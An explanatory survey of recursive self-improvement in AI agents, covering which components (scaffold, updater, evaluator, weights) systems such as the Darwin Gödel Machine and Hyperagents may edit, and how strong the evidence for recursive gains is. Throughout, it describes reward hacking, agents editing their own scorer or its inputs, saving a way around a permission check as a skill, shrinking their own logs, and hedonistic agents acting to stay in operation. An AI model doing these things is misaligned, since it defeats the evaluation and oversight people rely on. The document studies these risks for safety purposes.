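# Which Parts of a Self-Improving AI System Should Be Editable, and in What Order

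## The parts of a self-improving system and how a change is made

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better version of itself, which then helps make the next one. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Yampolskiy (2015) quoted Good's argument in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* and added that no working recursively self-improving software existed yet.

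Language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, can now write and edit working programs, including the programs that surround them. Researchers have built systems that edit their own instructions, stored notes and code, test the result and continue from the edited version. A *self-improving system* is an AI system that makes lasting changes to itself or its successor, and the changed version helps make the next change. Some definitions require much more. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. By that standard, the company wrote, "We are not there yet".

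### Three kinds of improvement

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, which is a program built around a language model. The agent reads a bug report, edits the company's code and runs commands until the bug is gone. It can improve in three distinct ways.

A self-improving system can revise a single answer. For example, an agent writes a fix, runs the tests, sees one fail and rewrites the fix. It keeps nothing it learned once the task ends. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such methods, including repeated sampling and search. These methods use more computation on the current question and typically leave no lasting change.

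A self-improving system can keep a change for later use. For example, after an agent loses an hour to a test that fails unless the database is running, it saves a note to start the database first and loads that note in every later task.

The agent can also change the process that makes later changes. Suppose it has a routine that reads the day's failures and decides which notes to save. If the agent rewrites that routine, the new version will choose every future note. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls the three cases local improvement, persistent system adaptation and recursive development.

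Whether a change counts as adaptation or recursion does not depend on the kind of component it alters. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to grasp. Better grasping is adaptation, a gain in skill. If the system also finds that it lacks experience of slipping objects, changes how it collects data and reuses the new procedure in later training, that is recursion, because it has revised the source of its skills. Either change might be made in the neural network, in memory or in code. For the coding agent, a note about databases and a note about how to write good self-edits could be neighbouring lines in one file, so a rule that allows edits to "memory" may allow more than its author intended.

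Changing the improvement process does not necessarily make it better. Yampolskiy requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Designing a faster type of memory would meet this requirement, but buying more memory chips would only speed the system up. The gains from recursion can also run out. In his example, a program that optimises other programs for speed is applied to its own source code. The first pass might gain 20 percent and the next 3 percent, and after a few more the gain is zero. This matters for measurement, and the central point of *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) is that evidence of a better product cannot substitute for evidence of a better improvement process.

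### The components of a coding agent

The company's coding agent has seven components, and the agent could in principle edit any of them.

| Component | What it does in the coding agent | A possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The trained neural network that reads text and chooses the next action; its learned numbers are its *weights* | Train it further on the agent's own successful fixes |
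| Memory | Holds notes from earlier tasks | Add "start the database first" |
| Skills and tools | Reusable procedures and small programs, such as a file editor | Let the editor replace single lines |
| Scaffold code | The prompts and program code that call the model, pass it results and decide when to stop | Write three fixes and pick the best |
| Updater | Reads past results and proposes changes to the agent | Rewrite the instructions for diagnosing failures |
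| Evaluator | The tests, scoring rule or judging model that decides which changes count as improvements | Drop a slow test |
| Permissions and logs | Limit which files and networks the agent can reach, and record what it did | Grant access to the internet |

Memory, skills and tools, and scaffold code make up the *scaffold*, which many papers call the harness. The base model acts through it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) observes that both people and the agent can inspect and edit the scaffold from outside, which makes it the most concrete place for an agent to rewrite itself. These edits can leave the weights unchanged, so an auditor who checks only whether the model changed would miss a rewritten scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) singles out this gap.

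Some papers call the updater the *meta agent*. It may be a separate program from the agent it edits. In ADAS, an earlier system, a meta agent rewrites a single function of another agent and never edits itself. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by contrast, the same program does the coding work and edits its own entire codebase, including its prompts.

Whether a change counts as better depends on an evaluator, and Chen and colleagues trace every failure of self-improvement they survey to this dependence. If the evaluator measures the wrong thing, the system can raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. People can check the evaluator against an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known correct answers. Permissions, logs, monitors and human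 approvals are among the *oversight mechanisms* that people use to observe and stop the system.

### One round of change

A change to the coding agent goes through four steps: propose, test, select and install. Suppose the agent's editing tool can only overwrite whole files, and the agent keeps garbling long ones. The updater reads the logs of recent failures, finds the pattern and writes a new tool that replaces single lines. It edits a copy, so the agent in service doesn't change. The evaluator then runs the edited copy on a set of bugs with known fixes. The system keeps the change only if it passes a check called the *acceptance test*. Then a program or person with *commit authority* puts the new version into service. Commit authority is the power to install a change, which is separate from the power to propose one. If the new tool later turns out to corrupt files, the company does a *rollback*,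 which means returning to the earlier version.

*Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, sets numerical limits for these steps. Its meta agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, reads evidence from recent runs and proposes one edit, stating the root cause and the failures the edit should fix. The kernel, a program the meta agent cannot alter, checks that the edit touches at most 12 files and none of the kernel's own. It then grades the edited version on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The edit passes only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. A gain above 0.3 is held for human review, presumably because such a large jump may indicate a fault in the test. The kernel also compares the meta agent's predictions with the results for each task, and the system uses a meta agent less often if its predictions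 keep failing.

A round can introduce a fault as easily as an improvement. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other saves it as a skill, earns a high score for the finished task and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on records of that work may learn to do the same. An evaluator that scores finished tasks and ignores permission violations will keep selecting for this behavior.

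### The round in symbols

Gong and colleagues write the state of the system at time *t* as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

Here *B* is the computational substrate, meaning the hardware and basic execution layer, where access control and isolation sit. *A* collects the agent's stored artifacts: memory *M*, skills *K*, tools *T*, workflows *W* and so on. The weights are *θ*. Outside the state stand the updater *U*, the evaluator *J* and the experience *X* that the system has gathered from its environment. One round then reads:

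$$\mathcal{D}_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\cdot \mid S_t, X_t)$$

$$\Delta_t^{\star} \sim \mathrm{Select}_{J_t}(\mathcal{D}_t)$$

$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

In the first line, the updater uses the current state and experience to produce a set of candidate changes, *D*. In the second, the system uses the evaluator to select one of them, *Δ\**. In the third, the function *F* installs that change to produce the next state. The sign ~ means that chance is involved, so the same updater can produce different candidates on another run. The equations do not guarantee that the new state is more capable or safer than the old one.

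With the new editing tool, only *T* changes between *S* at time *t* and *S* at time *t*+1. The updater *U* and evaluator *J* also have time indices because they can change. Scores from different rounds are comparable while both stay the same. If an edit changes *U*, the next candidates come from a different updater. If it changes *J*, the scoring standard changes, and a rising score no longer proves that the agent fixes more bugs. Gong and colleagues therefore want any change to *U* or *J* tracked as part of the system's evolving configuration.

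Self-improving systems can be described along three dimensions. *Persistence* is how long an update keeps affecting the system, from a single task to later sessions and versions. *Mutable scope*, also called *editable scope*, is the set of components the system can change, from its outputs up to its evaluator and update procedures. *Loop closure* is how much of each round of improvement runs without outside intervention. Chen and colleagues divide loop closure into three levels. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal selects changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

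A system can be high on one of these dimensions and low on another. One agent might retrain its own weights but wait for a person's approval each time, while another might run a closed loop that edits only its notes. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, nearly all of which describe systems that keep a human on the loop and improve against a fixed, external evaluator. They say the serious safety stakes lie in the rare combination of a closed loop and an editable evaluator.

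### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working program that runs this loop. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change helps. The newer program replaces proof with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring. The main experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

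The run begins with one simple coding agent. Its base model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), whose weights never change. It has two tools, one for shell commands and one that views files and overwrites them whole. Each of 80 iterations then produces a new agent:

1. The program picks a *parent* from the *archive*, the stored collection of earlier versions.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and describes one improvement in the form of a bug report.
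3. The parent carries out that improvement in a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the *child*.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and if it solves over 40 percent of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two, another 140.
5. A child that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive. The program discards the rest.

The acceptance test in step 5 is weak: a child that scores below its parent still gets in. The benchmark score does its work in step 1, through the choice of parents. For an agent *i* that solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, the selection weight is

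$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and the chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20 percent (0.047). Weak versions thus keep a real chance of becoming parents. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent did in fact pass through two dips in score.

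The changes the program found included an editing tool that works on single lines and a workflow that makes several attempts and picks the best. The score rose from 20 to 50 percent in a run that took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In step 2, the o1 model also receives the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so a proposal could in principle carry answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

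The agent could not edit the base model, the benchmark, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, or the sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits. Part of the updater was also off limits. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent could get better at carrying out proposals, but the step that writes them was handmade and fixed. This design relies on the fact that fixing bugs and editing one's own code are much the same skill. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing itself. The system in *Hyperagents* puts the task-solving part and the meta agent into one editable program, so the agent can rewrite the proposal step as well.

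### The same loop at AI companies

At AI companies, the loop runs through people, agents and training runs, and no single program rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as recursive improvement as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Yampolskiy calls the mixture of human scientists and software indirect recursive improvement. At Anthropic, people set the goals, Claude writes most of the code and runs experiments, and an automated Claude reviewer looks for defects before a change enters the codebase. A training run eventually produces a new model, which takes over this work. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, so humans hold commit authority there. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and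 colleagues (2026) roughly calculated that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

Whether the updater is a short script or a research department, the people responsible for it have to decide which parts the system may edit, such as the coding agent's notes and tools, its weights, or the tests that grade it. They also have to decide in what order to open those parts to editing, since an edit to the evaluator changes how every later edit is judged. For each part, they have to decide which tools must exist first, such as a rollback that restores the old behaviour or an anchor good enough to expose a bad evaluator.

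## What existing systems may edit and what they keep fixed

Existing systems differ considerably in which parts are editable and which are fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* both rewrite their own scaffolds. *Self-Taught Optimizer*, or STOP, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024), starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on itself. The agent in *Gödel Agent*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), rewrites its own code, including the code that does the rewriting. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues (2025) built at Google DeepMind, searches for better programs for scientific and algorithmic problems. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), a model writes its own training examples and then updates its weights on them. Hyperagents, the successor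 to the Darwin Gödel Machine, makes the whole updater editable.

| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The updater, a program that improves other programs | Base model, tasks and scoring |
| *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* | Its entire codebase, including prompts | Base model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and workflow | Base model, the step that writes proposals, benchmark, rules for the archive and for choosing parents, sandbox |
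| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a problem that a user supplies | Base models, the user's scoring code |
| Gödel Agent | Its own code, including the updater | Base model |
| Hyperagents | The task-solving program and the updater | Base model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, rule for choosing parents (open in one trial) |
| *Self-Adapting Language Models* | Weights, through training examples that the model writes | The outer training loop, which rewards useful examples |

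AlphaEvolve is a borderline case because it usually improves programs other than its own. Such cases are fairly common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 52 of them the system changes a part of itself, in 25 it changes something it later uses, and in 13 it improves a separate target.

Researchers may freeze a component for safety, to save money, or to isolate the effect of changing something else, so a frozen part is not necessarily one they thought dangerous to edit. In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator, task data, base model, number of rounds and parent rule fixed for safety, to stop the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They also fix the parent rule because, if it changed during a run, they could not tell how much of the gain came from the agent's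 edits to itself. The base models are closed, so the researchers had no direct access to the weights.

### How Hyperagents works

The first version is deliberately simple. Its task agent, which solves problems, makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta agent, the updater, receives the instruction "Modify any part of the codebase", the code's location, earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left. Because both agents are in one Python program, the updater can change the prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and number and order of model calls in either agent. Each round has a time limit.

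Without being instructed to, the updater built tools for making better edits. It added a file that tracks scores across versions, a memory that stores explanations of what went wrong, and a check for lopsided predictions. On a task that involves predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, one version predicted acceptance 99 percent of the time and was right 49 percent of the time. After the check exposed this imbalance, a later version reached 63 percent accuracy.

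The list of editable parts also includes the agent's logging. An agent that can improve its logging can also make it record less, so any record that people rely on for oversight would have to sit outside the editable program. Zhang and colleagues logged every prompt, tool call, code change and result, and released the logs. They ran the agents' code in containers with limits on time, memory and computing power and no general access to outside networks. They also withheld the final test tasks from both agents, which prevents the agents from copying test answers but does not rule out reward hacking on the training tasks. The researchers expect such safeguards to become less effective as these systems grow more capable, because the systems may change faster than people can audit them.

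They argue that every system has some fixed parts, such as its hardware and its objective, but they describe making more of them editable as future work, starting with the evaluation and the search process, then the execution environment and eventually the hardware. The Red Queen Gödel Machine already replaces its own evaluators, under conditions that a later section describes.

### A frozen updater against an editable one

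The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. Hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. The gains are similar, so letting Hyperagents edit the rest of the updater brought no clear advantage in coding, where skill at the task already carries over to self-editing.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two other tasks, paper review and robotics. In the robotics task, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn from the score. The agent practises by writing reward functions for walking forward. On the final test, it must write one that gets the robot's torso as high as possible.

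In the control condition, the original updater made every edit. New versions could contain a rewritten updater, but the system never used it. The researchers also tested the Darwin Gödel Machine after rewriting its fixed proposal step by hand for these tasks. They ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The figures are median scores on the final test, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

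| Task | Original updater throughout | Editable updater | Fixed proposal step, customised by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) |
| Robot reward design | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Much of the large gap on paper review may come from formatting. The first agent returned its answers in the wrong format, so it scored 0.0 regardless of how well the model could judge the papers. With the original updater, the median run apparently never fixed this. An agent that used the right format and accepted nearly every paper would score about 0.5, as the lopsided version did. Roughly 0.5 of the 0.710 could therefore come from fixing the format, which leaves about 0.2 for better judgement. The robot task is less affected because its starting score was 0.060 rather than 0.0, although many of the first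 reward functions failed to run.

The comparison also uses only five runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the editable updater beat the frozen one on both tasks with p < 0.05, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. If each run counts as one pair, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32 (about 0.031) for the one-sided test, which requires predicting in advance which method will win, and 0.0625 for the two-sided test. In that case, the result is significant only with the one-sided test.

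The last column of the table weakens the experiment's evidence for making the updater editable. The fixed proposal step that people had customised performed nearly as well as the editable updater on both tasks, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The frozen updater in the control was extremely weak, and a better one might have closed most of the gap between the control and the editable updater. The editable updater did clearly save people the work of writing a new proposal step for each task.

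It may also have used more computing power. The experiment gave each method the same number of rounds, but an edited agent can make more model calls within a round, up to the time limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the methods at equal compute as a next step. They also say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

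### Moving the updater to a new task

An updater that has become better at improving agents should also help on a task it has never worked on. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took systems that had developed on paper review and robot rewards and had them grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They held the updater fixed and gave it 50 rounds to improve the task agent.

The original updater and original task agent gained 0.0, while the transferred pair gained 0.630 (0.540–0.630). The researchers also transferred each half separately. The transferred updater gained 0.620 (0.550–0.660) with the original task agent. The transferred task agent gained 0.100 with the original updater, though the interval was very wide (0.0–0.560). Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the updater. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained 0.0 in the same kind of test, so whatever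 they had learned did not carry over.

This is good evidence that the updater had learned something general, although part of what it learned may be modest. The original task agent scored 0.0 on mathematics grading because of a formatting fault that the updater had already dealt with once in paper review.

The advantage also shrank over a longer run. When the researchers let the updater keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred system reached 0.640 and a system that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Transfer seems to have given the system a head start but had no clear effect on its final score.

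### Letting the system choose its parents

In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues also made one of the fixed parts, parent selection, editable. The system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest version in the archive could rewrite the selection method. The evaluator stayed fixed. The scores below are averages over paper review and robot reward design.

| Method of choosing parents | Average test score |
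|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Editable by the system | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Written by hand and fixed | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In every run, the system soon rediscovered a known family of search rules, which favor versions that have had few children. It then added bonuses for diversity and recency, and adjustments for slow progress. The researchers suspect that this complexity made the editable method less reliable than the simple handwritten rule.

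The trial gives no performance reason to make parent selection editable yet. Doing so may also be risky, because a version that chooses the parents could favour its own lineage, though the trial did not test for this.

### Frozen weights and editable code

Six of the seven systems leave the base model's weights unchanged. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that an agent that rewrites its tools may still extend what it can do, so an auditor who assumes that fixed weights keep a system near its starting point, and checks again only when someone retrains the model, could miss these changes.

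The argument starts with a simple sum. Let *V* be the quality of the agent's work, *z*₀ its first draft and *η*ₜ the minimum average gain in round *t*. After *T* rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}[V(z_T)] \ge V(z_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

In the first regime, quality can never exceed some ceiling *B*, so the total gain over the starting quality *V*(*z*₀) is at most *B* − *V*(*z*₀). An agent that starts at 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.7 can gain only 0.3, however many rounds it runs, so its gains per round must shrink towards zero. In the second regime, every round adds at least some fixed amount, such as 0.01. There can be no fixed ceiling in this case, because quality would pass it after enough rounds.

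According to the paper, the gains fade if the set of changes that the agent can reach stays the same, but they might last if the agent keeps enlarging that set. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and keep it for later rounds. It can then check fixes that it could not check before, even though the model itself has not changed. The gains may still fade as the set grows, because each enlargement may be worth less than the one before.

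The rest of the argument assumes that rewriting the scaffold can extend what a system can do while its weights stay frozen, and that for any given weights there is a level of quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Together, these assumptions imply that frozen weights eventually limit the system, but an auditor cannot tell from them how high the limit is or how quickly the system will approach it. A system could pass its safety tests in March, rewrite its tools in April and be much more capable in May with the same weights.

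Both assumptions can be challenged. The second looks doubtful if the scaffold can call a stronger model over the internet or train a new one, because the original weights would no longer set the limit. The second assumption also requires quality to have a maximum, which makes sense for a test suite but less so for scientific discovery.

No one has directly tested the first assumption yet. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes but does not run an experiment that would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If the richer scaffolds solve no additional tasks even after many attempts, the hypothesis fails.

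Its own data show agents slowing down. Two Claude models revised their fixes for 55 real bug reports, and the stronger model's average gain per revision fell from 0.156 to 0.029 over three revisions. But the easy tasks drop out first, which leaves less to gain in later rounds. The slowdown may also be a normal part of editing, because the amount of code changed declined from one commit to the next in real development sessions, both those with AI agents and those by human programmers before AI tools existed.

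*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves, in a toy setting with no neural network, that locking part of a system can put some behaviours out of reach. A program has eight inputs and seven gates, and each gate can be AND, OR or XOR. All seven start as AND. A repair agent that may edit only the four gates nearest the inputs can produce 3⁴ = 81 different behaviours, while one that may edit all seven can produce 3⁷ = 2,187. Some behaviours need an OR at the final gate, so no search can find them while that gate is locked. With all seven gates open, feedback about failed attempts cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10 but did not add any reachable behaviours.

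In this setting, the editable scope determines which solutions the agent can reach, and feedback determines how fast it finds them. It is less certain whether real coding agents behave the same way. Lu widened the agent's permissions from outside, whereas the scaffold hypothesis concerns agents that widen their own scope. A wider scope also gives the agent more possibilities to search, so it can lower the success rate when the search budget is small.

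How much an editable updater helps seems to depend on the strength of the base model. STOP's self-improved updater helped with GPT-4 as the base model, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, a weaker open model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites a similar result by Xue and Yang (2026), who let a model design its own improvement process. A strong model did better this way than more rigid methods, but a medium one did worse. Making the updater editable could therefore become worthwhile after a model upgrade, even if it isn't today.

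### How well the evidence supports claims of recursive gain

A rising score during a run is weak evidence even that the product has improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* illustrates this with a system whose proposals are all useless. The evaluator's scores contain random error, and the system keeps any version that scores higher than the current one. After *N* proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

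$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}$$

With 99 proposals, the system accepts about four. If the errors are normally distributed, its best score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error, even though the true gain is zero. A test on unused tasks would reveal this, and 60 percent of the 90 studies report one. Only 22 percent ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results independently each time.

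Showing that the updater has improved is harder. Suppose an early updater raises one agent's score by 0.1, and a later updater raises a different agent's score by 0.8. The second agent might have been easier to improve. To rule this out, researchers have to give both updaters the same starting agent and budget. Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better updater. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, and in 22 the proposed method does better. But only four compare an earlier and a later updater from identical starting points on equal budgets. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the updated version added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. AIDE² compared an updater it had discovered with a human-designed one from the same start, over three runs each. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and its developers called the result inconclusive.

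A language model did the audit's first round of coding, and a human coder then independently checked a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader sided with the human in 174 of the 177 disagreements between the human and the model. Among the self-described recursive systems in that sample, 45 percent had tested on unused tasks and 14 percent had audited repeated runs, so the figures for all 90 studies probably overstate how common these practices are. The audit also counts only what papers report. A missing comparison leaves a claim untested but does not show it to be false.

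Among the systems in the table, STOP ran the comparison from identical starting points, and the result was mixed across base models. Gödel Agent compared itself with a different method at a different cost. According to the audit, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents compared an updater that changes during a run with one that does not. This can show that letting the updater change helped over the run, but it cannot show that the later updater was better than the earlier one on the same agent, because the two arms soon hold different agents.

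The audit also rejected the transfer test in *Hyperagents* as a comparison from identical starting points, because the task agent had been transferred along with the updater. The audit's search closed on 17 October 2026, before the 3 November revision of *Hyperagents*, which reports a test in which Zhang and colleagues transferred only the updater. Both updaters in that test worked on the same original task agent for 50 rounds, so the objection about starting points doesn't apply. However, the updaters may not have used equal compute, and the original agent still began with a formatting fault. Repeating the test at equal compute, with a task agent that already answers in the right format, would show how much of the 0.620 reflects a better updater.

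## What goes wrong when a system can change how it is judged

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents rewrote large parts of themselves, but a fixed evaluator scored every version. Suppose the software company moves the program that runs and counts the tests into the folder that its coding agent may edit. The agent can then raise its score either by fixing more bugs or by changing what counts as a fixed bug.

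### The argument for protecting the evaluator

The argument for keeping the evaluator out of a self-improving system's reach is based on how selection works. The system builds on the versions that score well, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it chooses parents. The score is the only measure of improvement that selection uses, so selection favours any change that raises it, including changes unrelated to fixing bugs.

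Editing the scorer can be the easiest way to raise the score. An agent may need hours to fix a difficult bug that affects one task, but only seconds to change the scoring code and improve its results on every task. The change can also be accidental. An updater that drops slow tests to save money might happen to drop the ones the agent fails. Even rare edits of this kind matter because selection tends to keep them. If one proposal in 200 loosens the scorer, a run of 80 proposals has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one such edit, and a run of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance.

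The edited scorer also judges later changes. If every version carries its own scorer, a later version that restores the original scorer will score lower and lose. If all versions share one scorer and it now passes everything, good and bad versions score the same, so selection no longer favours the good ones. In both cases the score gives no sign that anything needs repair.

These premises are not equally secure. Selection follows the score by design, but whether editing the scorer is easier than improving at the task depends on what the system can edit and how hard the task is. Whether the damage lasts depends on which scorer is used to test the edit. If the company tests each candidate with the scorer that was in use before the edit, a candidate gains no advantage by loosening the scorer. The argument applies only to edits made by the system being evaluated. It is not a reason for people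 to keep a bad evaluator, and an evaluator that never changes has its own faults.

### Agents that can edit their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when an agent would choose to change its *utility function*, the standard by which it judges outcomes. This function gives every history of events a score between 0 and 1. With each action in the model, the agent both does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will use at the next step. If it chooses the same function again, it has not modified itself.

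The agent always takes the action with the highest expected total score. The outcome depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future, and on whether it foresees that an edit will change its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in how they calculate the value *Q* of an action at time *t*:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\right]$$

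$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\right]$$

*u*ₜ is the current utility function, and *u*ₖ₊₁ is the one in force after step *k*. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. "Old" means the agent predicts the future as if it will keep choosing actions the same way, and "new" means it accounts for how the edit will change its choices.

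The *hedonistic agent* judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1. With *γ* = 0.9, this gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible because no single score can exceed 1. After the edit, the agent's actions in the world no longer affect its score. In the worst case, it acts only to stay in operation and keep collecting that score, which could make it hard to stop.

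The *ignorant agent* judges the future by its current utility function but does not account for how an edit will change what it does later. It therefore assigns the same value to editing and not editing. It has no incentive to tamper, but nothing in its planning prevents it from damaging itself by accident.

The *realistic agent* also uses its current function, and it predicts how an edit would change its later behaviour. It rejects any edit that would make its future self do worse by its current function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

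"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it overwrite its own utility function. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops trying to win. A realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, because its future self would win fewer games if every move earned a perfect score.

### A worked example

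Suppose the coding agent can either do honest work, which has a true value of 10 and a score of 10, or edit the scorer, which leads to a true value of 2 and a score of 100. Assume the original scorer is accurate and the edit takes no time. The true value falls only because the agent does careless work once the edited scorer rewards everything.

| Agent | Expected value of honest work | Expected value of editing the scorer | Choice |
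|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Edits the scorer |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 10 | 2 | Does honest work |

The hedonistic agent uses the edited scorer's figure of 100. The ignorant agent expects to keep working as before, so it counts 10 for both options. If it settles the tie with a coin toss, the average true value is 6. The realistic agent predicts the careless work and rates it 2 using the original scorer.

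A self-improving system can make the hedonistic choice even if no part of it has goals or makes plans. If each version is graded by its own scorer, the selection rule will keep the version that reports 100. If the rule instead grades every version with the scorer from before the edit, that version will get a 2 and the rule will keep the honest one. The company can therefore make its selection process behave like the realistic agent without knowing anything about the model's goals. This works only if the old scorer is accurate and the edited version cannot interfere with its inputs.

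The result for realistic agents also requires the agent to know which of its actions would modify it and what would follow. A real agent would have to learn these consequences, so Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this condition an important next step. They also assume that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about the world depend on whether it has modified itself. In practice, an edit might alert the company, whose reaction would change what happens next. On the other hand, the model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which is more than real agents can do, so the reassuring result also covers agents with fewer opportunities.

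The proof also does not cover tampering with the information that reaches the utility function. It shows that a realistic chess agent will leave its goal alone, but the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

### Tampering with the scorer and with what it sees

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it more reward, which is computed by a program called the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with its inputs. In the paper's example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. The reward function is intact, but it computes the reward from a false location.

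Tampering with the scoring code or its inputs differs from ordinary gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing how the reward is produced. Locking the scoring code prevents only direct edits to that code. It doesn't protect the inputs unless they are locked too, and it doesn't prevent gaming.

One example of tampering with the reward function takes place in a small grid world that contains rocks and diamonds. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on other squares that change the function directly. How the agent behaves depends heavily on how it plans.

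| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Judges the future by its current function and foresees how a new function would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its current function and plans as if that function will never change | Does not avoid the user or tamper, and collects diamonds as intended |
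| Treats the intended goal as unknown and the user's correction as evidence about it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

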